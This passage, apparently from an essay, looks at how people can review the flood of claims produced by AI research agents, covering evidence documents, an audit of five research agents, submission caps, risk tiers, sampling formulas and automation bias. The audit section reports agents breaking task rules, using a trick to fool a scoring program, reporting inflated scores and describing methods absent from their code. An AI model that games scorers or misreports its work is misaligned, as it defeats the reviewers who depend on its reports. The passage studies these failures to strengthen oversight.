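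*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found the same imbalance in the output of several models before any human check. Tailoring the instructions increased the share of relevant data the models captured by up to 15%. The paper recommends different levels of automation for different types of data, and *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, supports this. In that study, 73% of the AI's extractions were accurate. The AI got 25% of cost figures wrong but only 9% of patient characteristics, which were the data it most often left out, at 18%. Knowing the type of a claim therefore gives a reviewer some idea of how it's likely to fail. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, by Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, found that half of the AI tool's entries matched the human ones only partly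 or deviated from them, while in 29% the tool had extracted more than the person.

Two smaller experiments measured time more directly. For *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators each worked on two trial protocols, one with a spreadsheet that an AI had filled in and one with an empty spreadsheet. The median time was 90 minutes with the AI's spreadsheet and 150 minutes without it, a 40% reduction. In a pilot for *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers took 83 seconds per item with AI suggestions and were 85% accurate, compared with 114 seconds and 80% without. This is weak evidence because only two people took part. They found the AI's answers imperfect and valued them mainly for showing where in the paper to look.

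These savings are relative to doing the whole job by hand, so checking still took 60% of that time in the first experiment and 73% in the second. OpenAI's researchers, who receive nearly six days of agent work each day, would need checking to take less than 18% to keep up. A pre-filled table helps a team that used to fill in its own, but it helps much less when agents produce several times what people ever did, unless reviewers also check less of the output.

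Users estimate similar savings. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates a system for literature reviews, 49% of participants estimated that it saved them between a quarter and a half of their time, and 27% estimated more. Participants also repeatedly asked for evidence that was easier to trace and clearer points at which to check by hand.

### When the reviewer's agreement is the measure

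*Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification*, presented at the health-economics conference ISPOR Europe 2026, looked at how a reviewer uses AI recommendations in practice. Artur Nowak, Ewa Borowiack, Ewelina Sadowska and Monika Opalek, who wrote it, all work for Evidence Prime, the vendor of Laser AI, the tool they tested. The task was to decide which papers belonged in a review of drug safety, using about 100 papers for each of five drugs. For every paper, the tool answered a set of screening questions, gave its reasoning, highlighted passages and recommended a decision, which an experienced reviewer then accepted or rejected.

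The recommendations closely matched the reviewer's decisions. The tool had recommended including 98.8% of the papers the reviewer included (sensitivity) and excluding 98.2% of the papers the reviewer excluded (specificity). On individual questions, the reviewer disagreed with the tool at most 2% of the time.

The study judged the tool's decisions against those of a reviewer who had already seen them. If the tool was wrong and the reviewer went along with it, the study counted a success. An excellent tool would produce high agreement, but so would a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The test would have been better if the reviewer had decided before seeing the tool's recommendation. The reported accuracy, 97.9%, is also lower than both the sensitivity and the specificity. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so this can't happen if all three figures come from the same pooled count.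 Perhaps some of them are averages over the five drugs.

Laser AI shows reviewers a highlighted passage from the paper and the tool's reasoning, and these two aids may well have opposite effects. Because the passage comes from the paper, it can contradict the tool's answer, and a reviewer who reads it has a chance to notice. The reasoning comes from the same system as the answer and will usually be consistent with it. It can still help if it contains a step the reviewer can test, such as a calculation or a date. Otherwise it mainly makes the answer more persuasive, whether or not the answer is right.

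The size of either effect is unclear. None of the experiments above compared reviewers who saw an explanation with reviewers who saw only the answer, so the gains in speed and accuracy can't be attributed to explanations. In their comments, the two researchers in the pilot at least favoured passages over reasoning. Until there is better evidence, it seems safer to put the passage first in the row and keep the agent's argument behind a link.

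### ScientistOne: evidence attached before the prose

ScientistOne, an agent from Google that runs experiments and writes papers about them, builds and checks its evidence document before it writes the paper. It drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with one piece of evidence, such as a line in the experiment log or a bibliography entry. Software confirms that the evidence exists and that the main score matches the best run. A language model then looks for overclaims and contradictions, and the system revises the outline, dropping what it can't support.

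A final check tests each type of claim differently. Numbers have to match the log within a tolerance. A language model judges whether the abstract of a cited paper supports the claim, and software compares the description of the methods with the log. Of 639 numerical claims in 15 papers, 627 passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as a graphics card's "80GB" that the software had mistaken for a result.

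The system then strips all the tags from the finished paper. This makes the paper easier to read but removes what a human reviewer needs, so anyone who adopts the design should keep the tagged version.

Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers by ScientistOne and four other research agents. Each agent wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as moving data between clouds cheaply, and all of them used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit had four parts:

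- Software reran each solution and compared the result with the score in the paper. The permitted difference was 1%, or three standard deviations if that was larger.
- Five runs of a language model judged whether the code broke the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. The majority decided.
- Software looked up every reference in four scholarly databases.
- A language model compared the paper's method section with the code, again by majority over several runs.

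People reviewed everything that the first three checks flagged, and a sample of the judgments from the fourth.

| Agent | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | References not found | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
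| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The scores cover only 12 papers per agent because results on one problem depend on machine speed. AI Scientist-v2 did badly on the rules and methods checks, largely because its design is poorly suited to these tasks, and Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of comparisons on both.

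Across all the papers, including those on the fifth problem, they confirmed 22 errors in reported scores. In 13, the paper and the rerun measured the same thing but got different values. Nine of those gaps were under 5%, and in these the paper consistently reported the better score. In four, all from AI Scientist-v2, the reported score came from a different experiment than the code the agent had submitted. Two papers contained no usable score, two reported a different measure from the one the scoring program used, and one solution couldn't finish in the time allowed.

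One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the agent had added up an internal measure and presented the total as the benchmark score. The paper defined its own evaluation, compared the result with a baseline and drew reasonable conclusions from it, so someone who read only the text would have found nothing wrong. Another paper from the same agent reported a nearly correct score but attributed it to an algorithm that wasn't in the code. A row in the evidence document with the log entry beside the number and the code beside the description would have exposed both errors within minutes.

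The audit has gaps that matter for other kinds of research. It tested whether references exist, which is the easy part, but didn't test conclusions. Kosmos, the Edison Scientific agent, did worst on conclusions that combined data with literature. Nobody measured how many errors the audit missed, and it certainly missed some. One ScientistOne paper came with code that used a known trick to fool the scoring program, but only one of the five judgments flagged it, so the paper counts among the 15 clean ones. The same team designed the winning agent and the audit, and adapted the competing agents to the tasks, though it tried to be fair. Finally, every problem came with a program that scores the answer, and nobody has such a program for bus fleets.

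*EviGraph* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its agent builds a graph of its evidence and repairs weak links as it does the research. It had the highest overall score on its benchmark. Neither project measured whether its evidence structure helps a person check the work faster.

### fab: many reports on one question

ScientistOne tracks the claims in one paper. The 2026 prototype fab is for a researcher who has dozens of agents working on the same question and needs to decide what to believe at the end. Its developer deliberately leaves the final judgment to people.

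The researcher begins with a research contract, which specifies the question with some structure but leaves room for nuance. The developer wrote one on weak-to-strong generalisation, which concerns how well a strong AI model can learn from a weaker one's supervision. A good specification seems to help, because simply telling agents to investigate something tends not to work. It also gives the reviewer a fixed question to check each report against, which the evidence for individual claims can't provide.

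The agents work outside fab and can use any method, but each must return the same bundle of results, code, logs and a report. The developer also wants the agent's complete history to be open to inspection. Ideally, the bundle would include a snapshot from which the agent can resume, so that a reviewer who has doubts could ask for one more experiment without repeating the whole run.

The developer says fab isn't yet better than talking to the agents directly. The few runs so far were unremarkable and used only three agents, while the benefit should come with many more. Agents asked to explore different approaches often take similar routes and find the same three to five papers, so ten reports that agree may amount to one piece of evidence. Agents that maintain a shared knowledge base keep adding notes and rarely prune or merge them. Success is also hard to measure. The developer would consider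 fab successful if it changed a researcher's mind, but can't easily tell whether the agents would have done that without fab. One planned test is to have agents replicate research projects that people have finished.

### How much structure, and how long

The developer of fab expects oversight to break down if agents can return whatever they like, but accepts that a tighter format leaves less room for novelty. Liu and colleagues have evidence for both points. When AI agents worked from the structured package instead of the paper and its code, they answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4%, and succeeded in 64.4% of reproductions, up from 57.4%. On five open-ended tasks, the record of earlier failures sped agents up but could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches outside those of previous runs. Reading a list of failed attempts before looking at a problem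 may limit a person in the same way.

Fixed fields also shift errors to whatever they don't cover. Meng and colleagues' four types leave out qualitative observations and theoretical properties, which are harder to check automatically. Some of ScientistOne's weaker papers contained exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which the final check missed because it had no number to compare.

A reasonable compromise is to use fixed fields for the information every claim needs, add one free-text field for findings that don't fit, and expect to revise the form. The researcher who designed the form for the review of family-centred healthcare tried it on five studies and then added three columns, including one for harms and adverse events. In the bus report, an agent or the depot manager could use the free-text field to note that the depot's electricity connection can charge only a third of the fleet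 overnight.

But each added field makes the document longer, and it can easily become a second report that also needs review. If the agent fills in eight fields for each of 40 claims, the reviewer of the bus report has 320 cells to check. Two hours allows about 22 seconds per cell, which leaves no time to open a source. The problem gets worse if the document includes everything the agent did. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that experts may be unable to make sense of verbose agent logs, so relying mainly on records made for agents could hinder human oversight.

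Liu and colleagues deal with length by having agents read a short index first and open only the files they need. The same works for people. A field deserves a place in the visible row if

*p* × *s* > *c*

where *c* is the time it takes to read on every claim, *p* is the share of claims for which it makes a difference, and *s* is the time it saves on those. If evidence against a claim takes 15 seconds to read and saves a five-minute search for one claim in ten, it saves 30 seconds per claim on average and belongs in the row. A log that takes ten minutes to read and matters for one claim in fifty belongs behind a link. The formula counts only time, so a field that rarely saves any but sometimes reveals a serious error, such as what was not done, should stay visible anyway.

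## Choosing what a person checks

Even with a good evidence document, three reviewers can't properly check 2,400 claims a week. If nobody chooses which claims they read, they will work down the queue until they run out of time and may never reach the ones that matter most. It makes sense to choose in a fixed order, starting with the steps that take the least reviewer time. The first is to limit how many reports are commissioned, which reduces the number of claims to check. Software can then check everything that comes in. After that, people sort the remaining claims by how much damage an error would do, and take a random sample from those they don't plan to read.

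### Limiting what comes in

An organisation that runs its own agents can ask them for fewer reports. The team with the bus report receives 60 a week and can review about 22, at two hours each. Some of the 60 probably repeat one another, and others answer questions that nobody would have paid a person to look into. If each department has to rank its requests, the department can drop the weakest ones itself.

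Conferences don't have this option, because anyone may submit. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI now lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The programme committee, which has 99 members, expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. The STOC call for papers therefore set new rules:

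- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names and post the paper publicly. Reviewers can then put it into a language model without breaking confidentiality.
- One of the authors must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

Just after the November 2026 deadline, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, twice the usual number and more than the committee had expected. STOC may have withdrawn a few since then, because it withdraws any paper without a video, and the videos were due two weeks after the deadline. The rules may well have discouraged some people from submitting, but nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without them.

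A cap on submissions per author stops one person from flooding a conference, but it doesn't limit the total, since the number of authors can grow. Most authors also submit far fewer papers than a cap allows. ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions tripled to 60,000 in a year, set its cap at 20 papers, and fewer than 0.2% of its authors had exceeded that the year before.

The video requirement may do more than the cap. An author must spend at least 20 minutes on a video for every paper, however easily AI wrote it. Watching all 1,665 videos would take almost 700 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers choose whether to watch. They also let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

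The preprint archive arXiv has a similar problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October, arXiv has let each person upload only two papers a month, a limit it calls a stopgap. Rejected papers count too, because moderators must spend time on them (The Insider, 2026). But the limit applies only to the uploader, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns uploading.

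### Flow-by-Flow: a cap on hours

Naito proposes a more thorough kind of limit, called Flow-by-Flow, for institutions such as patent offices and journals, where anyone may submit and mistakes can do serious harm. Review there can be thorough only while the work arriving doesn't exceed reviewers' capacity (utilisation at or below 1). Hiring raises capacity once, but submissions can keep compounding. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years.

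Flow-by-Flow therefore fixes the hours. The institution sets a cap, say 100 reviewer hours a week, and reviewers carry any unfinished work over to the next week. To estimate how much time a submission will take, software counts features such as claims, pages and references, and divides each count by the usual number in the field. For three features, the resulting ratios *x* give the score

*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × max(1, *x*₃)^*w*₃

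The institution estimates the weights *w* from its own records of review times. With weights of 1, a submission with twice the usual number of claims, twice the references and half the pages scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. No factor can fall below 1, so having fewer pages doesn't cancel out the extra claims.

A submission with a modest score goes straight into the queue if its submitter is still within a personal allowance. For any other submission to get in, the submitter has to spend time on it under a verified identity, separately for each submission. In Naito's illustration, the submitter waits in an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission at eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. Naito doesn't recommend building the waiting room and uses it only to show that such a requirement is possible. A fee would work less well, because one high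 enough to matter to a rich company would shut out many other people.

No person or AI judges whether a submission is right before it enters the queue, because an AI judge would add its own errors and a human judge would use up the hours the cap is meant to protect.

The cap guarantees only that reviewers have enough time for what they read. The backlog can still grow, and if demand keeps compounding, the share of submissions that gets a review falls towards zero. But everyone can see a queue, whereas hardly anyone notices when reviewers start to skim. Naito cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

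In Naito's simulation, Flow-by-Flow delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The inputs are assumptions, and the benefit disappears if submitters learn to beat the score within about six years. Naito thinks they might need only one or two, since language models are good at rewriting a text to fit a limit. The more lasting benefit comes from the allowance per submitter, which Naito assumes will keep total volume below twice its starting level. That assumption looks optimistic, since STOC's submissions doubled in one year with an allowance in force.

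A limit on the number of submissions also encourages people to put more into each one. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A department allowed only one report could likewise request one with 120 claims. The bus team controls its own agents, so it doesn't need identity checks or waiting rooms, but it should set its limit in reviewer hours rather than number of reports.

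### Who loses when intake is capped

Any limit turns away some good work. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the five-paper cap might hurt students with a very active adviser. He also worries that reviewers will judge papers by the videos, which would disadvantage non-native English speakers.

ICLR also lets each author submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had none. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But many of these submissions were excellent. The organisers admit that the rule constrains some established researchers from neighbouring fields, as well as junior researchers with a backlog of good papers to resubmit. The rule also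 gives qualified reviewers a reason to be listed as authors on papers they didn't work on.

Having no limit also hurts newcomers, though nobody records the harm. Naito argues that overloaded reviewers fall back on signals such as affiliation and reputation.

A limit probably does less damage if the people it affects can choose what to put forward. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate. Similarly, a department that has to give up a third of its reports knows better than the reviewers which ones it can spare. Small departments may still do badly against large ones, so it's worth keeping a few places for requests chosen by lottery.

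### Running machine checks on everything

Before a person opens a report, software should check whatever it can. It can follow every link, search each source for the words quoted from it, redo the arithmetic and rerun the code. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a whole argument. These checks take almost no reviewer time, so they should run on every report, not just a sample.

A claim that fails a check can go back to the agent, but a person should glance at the failure first. Most of the numbers that ScientistOne's software flagged were false alarms, and an agent that "fixes" a correct claim makes it wrong.

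A pass should settle only the question that the software tested. Onweller and colleagues found that working links often lead to pages that don't support the claim. If a team moves claims into a lower risk tier because their links work, it will stop reading many of the claims whose sources don't support them.

Good machine checks also raise the average time a person spends on each remaining problem, because they remove the broken links and arithmetic errors that a person could have dealt with in seconds. A team that has just added such checks should measure its review capacity again.

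### Sorting by what an error would cost

The next step is to decide how closely a person should check each remaining claim. Four questions help with this. How much would an error cost? Could anyone undo the damage? Is the claim new, or have others already established it? And how many other results depend on it? For the bus report, the answers might look like this:

| Claim | Cost of an error | Reversible? | New? | What depends on it | Check |
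|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery buses lose 30% of their range on the coldest days | Wrong number of buses | Not after the order | Rests on one trial | The twelve routes, fleet size | Read the source, redo the calculation |
| Twelve routes need a midday charge | Wrong number of buses | Not after the order | The agent's own inference | Fleet size, total cost | Redo with the route schedules |
| Typical price of a depot charger | Budget somewhat off | Yes, until the city signs a contract | No | Total cost | Read the quoted passage |
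| Year in which another city bought its first battery buses | Almost nothing | Yes | No | Nothing | Random sample only |

Novelty mainly indicates how likely a claim is to be wrong, while the other questions concern the damage if it is. The damage should usually count for more. A claim with a 2% chance of being wrong and a possible cost of €500,000 has an expected cost of €10,000. A claim with a 30% chance of being wrong and a possible cost of €100 has an expected cost of €30. A reviewer who sorted by doubt alone would wrongly check the second claim first.

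Suppose four of the 40 claims in the bus report are in the top tier, seven in the middle and 29 at the bottom. A reviewer with two hours can spend 15 minutes on each of the top four and five minutes on each of the middle seven. That leaves 25 minutes, enough for five claims picked at random from the bottom tier.

The same questions apply to whole reports. If the departments cut their 60 requests to 40, and 12 of these lead to decisions as expensive as the bus purchase, the team can spend two hours on each of those 12 and half an hour on each of the other 28. That takes 38 of its 45 hours, a utilisation of 0.84, and leaves some slack for a bad week.

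### What breast screening shows about sorting

The best evidence that an AI can decide how much human reading something needs comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system first rated each scan's risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the scans rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk. The software also supported the radiologists as they read.

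The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 in the control group. It also reports no significant increase in false alarms and a 44.2% cut in screen reading. That cut follows almost directly from the sorting. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so the average scan had 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

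The results also held up over time. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings with AI, and 1.76 without. The trial met its goal of showing that this rate was no worse with AI. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and that 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups.

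This is strong evidence for sorting in breast screening, but it doesn't support leaving any scan unread, because at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial. The AI both sorted the scans and helped radiologists read them, and the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Doing the same for research is harder because nobody finds out how many errors the reviewers missed. The 80.5% comes from dividing the cancers found at screening by all known cancers, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Researchers can calculate this only because many missed cancers grow until a doctor finds them. Even then the total is uncertain, since the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 8.0 per 1,000 women in one and 6.8 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap, and some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later or never caused harm.

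A wrong winter range in a research report may never be exposed the way a later diagnosis exposes a missed case. A team can therefore use an AI sorter for years without discovering which claims it wrongly put in the bottom tier.

Breast screening is also easier in other ways. Radiologists look for the same disease in every scan, while research claims can go wrong in many different ways. The agents that write the reports change every few months. People and agents can also learn what gets a report through with little reading, whereas tumours don't adapt to the software that rates them. The Swedish result is more likely to carry over to work whose outcome soon becomes known, such as short-term forecasts. For other work, a team can at least test its sorter on old reports that specialists have checked in full.

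### Sampling the rest

The bottom tier of the 12 main reports contains 348 claims a week, and the reviewers read 60 of them. If a share *p* of the claims is wrong and a reviewer notices a share *d* of the errors, then each randomly chosen claim has a chance of *pd* of producing a found error. The chance that it produces none is 1 − *pd*. For *n* claims, the chance of finding nothing at all is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

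1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are wrong and a reviewer checks 20, the chance of catching at least one error is 64% if the reviewer notices every error and 40% if the reviewer notices half. It isn't pessimistic to assume the reviewer notices only half, given how many deliberate errors the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study missed.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and the pool of claims is large. If two of a report's 40 claims are wrong, checking 20 gives a 76% chance of including at least one of them, compared with the formula's 64%. However, errors from the same bad source tend to occur together, so a sample from a single report is less informative than one of the same size from many reports.

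A sample is more useful for judging the whole tier than for judging any one report. With *p* at 5% and *d* at half, checking the five bottom-tier claims from the bus report has only a 12% chance of finding an error. If something has gone badly wrong and 30% of the bottom-tier claims are false, the chance rises to 56%.

Suppose the reviewers find no errors in all 60 claims. The true error share could still be well above zero, and the usual way to say how far above is to find the largest share that would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. If the reviewers notice every error, this means solving

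(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which gives a *p* of 4.9%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that no errors in *n* claims puts the error share below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 60 claims, the limit is 5%.

If reviewers notice only a fraction *d* of errors, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). If they notice half, a clean sample of 60 shows only that the error share is probably below 10%, which would allow almost 29 errors among the 288 claims that nobody read. Four consecutive clean weeks would lower the limit to 2.5%, but only if the agent and the type of work stayed the same. The count should restart after a model update. The team also needs to measure its detection rate, because a sample can appear clean when the reviewer was careless.

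When a sample contains errors, the reviewers should correct them and also use them to estimate the error rate for the whole tier. If reviewers catch only half of the errors in what they read, finding three in 60 claims suggests that about 10% of the tier is wrong. The team then has to decide whether that rate is acceptable for claims of this type. If it isn't, the team has to read more of them or send the reports back.

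Random sampling is almost useless against rare errors that do great harm. If one bottom-tier claim in 1,000 contains such an error, 60 random checks have a 6% chance of finding one, or 3% if the checker misses half the errors in the claims they check. At that miss rate, a 95% chance of finding one would take 6,000 checks, or nearly two years at 60 a week. The only protection is to put every claim that could do this much harm if wrong in the top tier, even if it is very likely to be right.

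### Why every tier needs random checks

Sorting can fail without anyone noticing, especially if an AI does it. Suppose one language model both writes the reports and sorts the claims, and its training data contained many manufacturers' range figures, measured without cabin heating. It may then overstate a car's range and also rate the claim as routine. If half of all errors come from gaps the author and sorter share, a sorter that flags 90% of the other errors will flag only 45% of the total. A model from another company may help, but it has probably learned from much of the same text.

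Sorting by damage is less vulnerable to this than sorting by doubt, because the sorter doesn't have to know that a claim is wrong to see that the size of the fleet depends on it. The sorter can still misjudge what matters to the reader. The transport department could name the claims its decision depends on, and the depot manager might then mention the electricity connection that the report left out.

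Work also tends to shift to wherever it gets the least scrutiny. The Insider reports that some authors who send papers to arXiv split their work artificially into several parts, and a report can split a risky conclusion in the same way. "Twelve routes need a midday charge" obviously needs checking. If the background section instead mentions that routes over 170 km "may require additional charging", and an appendix lists the length of each route, the reader will reach the same conclusion, but neither passage will look important. This can happen without anyone intending it. A team that keeps the instructions that lead to the fewest corrections may end up favouring vague reports. People can also exploit the tiers more directly, for instance by labelling a request "background" to get the answer sooner.

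A tier that nobody samples will have no recorded errors, and the team may take this as proof that the sorting works. Random checks are the only regular way to find out how many errors the bottom tier contains. They also make it riskier to hide something there, because each bottom-tier claim in the bus report has a 17% chance of a proper check. This works only if software draws the sample, because reviewers who choose will tend to pick claims that look interesting or quick to check, and then the formulas no longer apply.

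The top tier needs random checks as well. A second reviewer can recheck a few of its accepted claims without seeing the first verdict. The random sample should also include claims that passed every machine check, since they may be wrong in ways the software doesn't test for.

The requests that the team turned down also deserve an occasional look. Before ICLR introduced the limit, it reviewed most papers that had no qualified reviewer among their authors, so it knows that many of them were excellent. A team that never runs any of the requests it refuses has no such evidence. It could run one or two a month, chosen at random, and ask the departments whether the answers would have changed a decision.

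## Keeping reviewers from approving without checking

Sorting and sampling help only if reviewers check the claims they open. They often don't, though rarely out of laziness. Someone who has opened 40 sources and found 40 sound claims has good evidence that the agent is reliable, and will naturally look less closely at the next one.

### Two ways to let an error through

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means giving a machine's suggestion more weight than the other evidence warrants.

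Suppose an agent claims that battery buses lose 30% of their range in winter, and the evidence document links the claim to an operator's trial. A complacent reviewer sees that the link works, remembers that this agent's sources are normally fine, and accepts the claim without opening the trial report. A reviewer with automation bias opens the report and reads on page 17 that the average loss over the whole winter was 18%, but assumes there was a good reason to use 30% and accepts the claim. More time per claim might help the complacent reviewer, but it does little for the second reviewer, who has already read the right page and trusted the agent over it.

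An agent can also leave something out. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, studied what people do the first time a reliable decision aid fails, either by giving wrong advice or by giving none. It classes following wrong advice as automation bias and failing to notice missing advice as complacency. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) instead counts both errors as automation bias. In the bus report, the agent left out the depot's electricity connection. Reviewers who rely on the agent to raise problems won't look for one it never raised.

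Naito traces these worries to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* pointed out that automation leaves people with the work they do worst, which is watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews the experiments that followed. They found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. A memo asking reviewers to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much. Giving them an hour without messages is more promising because it removes the competing tasks.

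### Why a better agent makes errors easier to miss

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

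Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from everything else. It did raise the criterion, which is how much evidence a person demands before reporting a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners showed no detectable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that the average is somewhat too high.

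The standard model behind these terms shows how much damage a higher criterion can do by itself. With sensitivity *d′* and criterion *c*,

share of errors noticed = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

share of sound claims wrongly flagged = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 3 and reads 1,000 claims, of which ten are wrong:

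| Criterion | Errors missed | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 of 10 (7%) | 66 of 990 | 67 |
| 1 | 3.1 of 10 (31%) | 6 of 990 | 9 |

The miss rates are close to those in the baggage task, although the reviewer is equally good at telling sound claims from wrong ones in both rows. The stricter criterion also produces far fewer mistakes in total. This may be why the effect is so hard to remove, since raising the criterion makes sense when wrong claims are rare, unless a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

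In this example, the shift adds 2.4 missed errors and prevents 60 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does less harm than about 25 false alarms. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, a missed error must waste less than about two hours of work. The shift is reasonable when checking a date in the background section, but it would be a serious mistake when checking the number of buses.

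A second explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. A reviewer, for example, might find a sentence on page 14 that matches the claim and stop before reaching one on page 17 that contradicts it.

Better agents still reduce the number of errors that get through review, but by less than they reduce the number of errors made. If the baggage figures applied to claims, reviewers would miss 7% of the errors from an agent that was wrong half the time, leaving 50% × 7% = 3.5% of claims wrong after review. They would miss 30% of the errors from an agent that was wrong 1% of the time, leaving 1% × 30% = 0.3%. The better agent makes 50 times fewer errors, but only about 12 times fewer get through. An organisation that used it to produce 12 times as many reports would let through about as many errors as before.

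### How far this applies to reading research

In the laboratory, people look at a picture for a few seconds and know what the target looks like, whereas an error in a research report has no fixed appearance and can take half an hour to find. The percentages almost certainly don't carry over to research review, but the direction of the effect probably does, since a reader also has to decide when to stop looking and how much doubt justifies an objection.

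Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Because research reviewers seldom get such feedback, the laboratory figures may overstate their problem.

Without feedback, people sometimes flag too much instead of too little. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. A reviewer of very good reports could similarly start to mark harmless wording as an error, and a manager who saw a steady stream of corrections in the records might mistake them for diligence.

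Errors are more common in some kinds of claim than in others. About four in ten of the Kosmos statements that combined data with literature were inaccurate. The low-prevalence effect should do the most harm among sourced facts and calculations that have already passed the machine checks. Most of the pooled experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, which may be a realistic error rate for such claims.

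### What people do with wrong AI answers

In the most relevant experiments, researchers deliberately give people wrong AI advice. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received sound recommendations for all six cases, and the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because the errors affected only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The setting was fairly favourable to the physicians, who had training, could consult other resources and did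 not have to look at the AI's answer.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows the effect of experience more clearly, though it didn't involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

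| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

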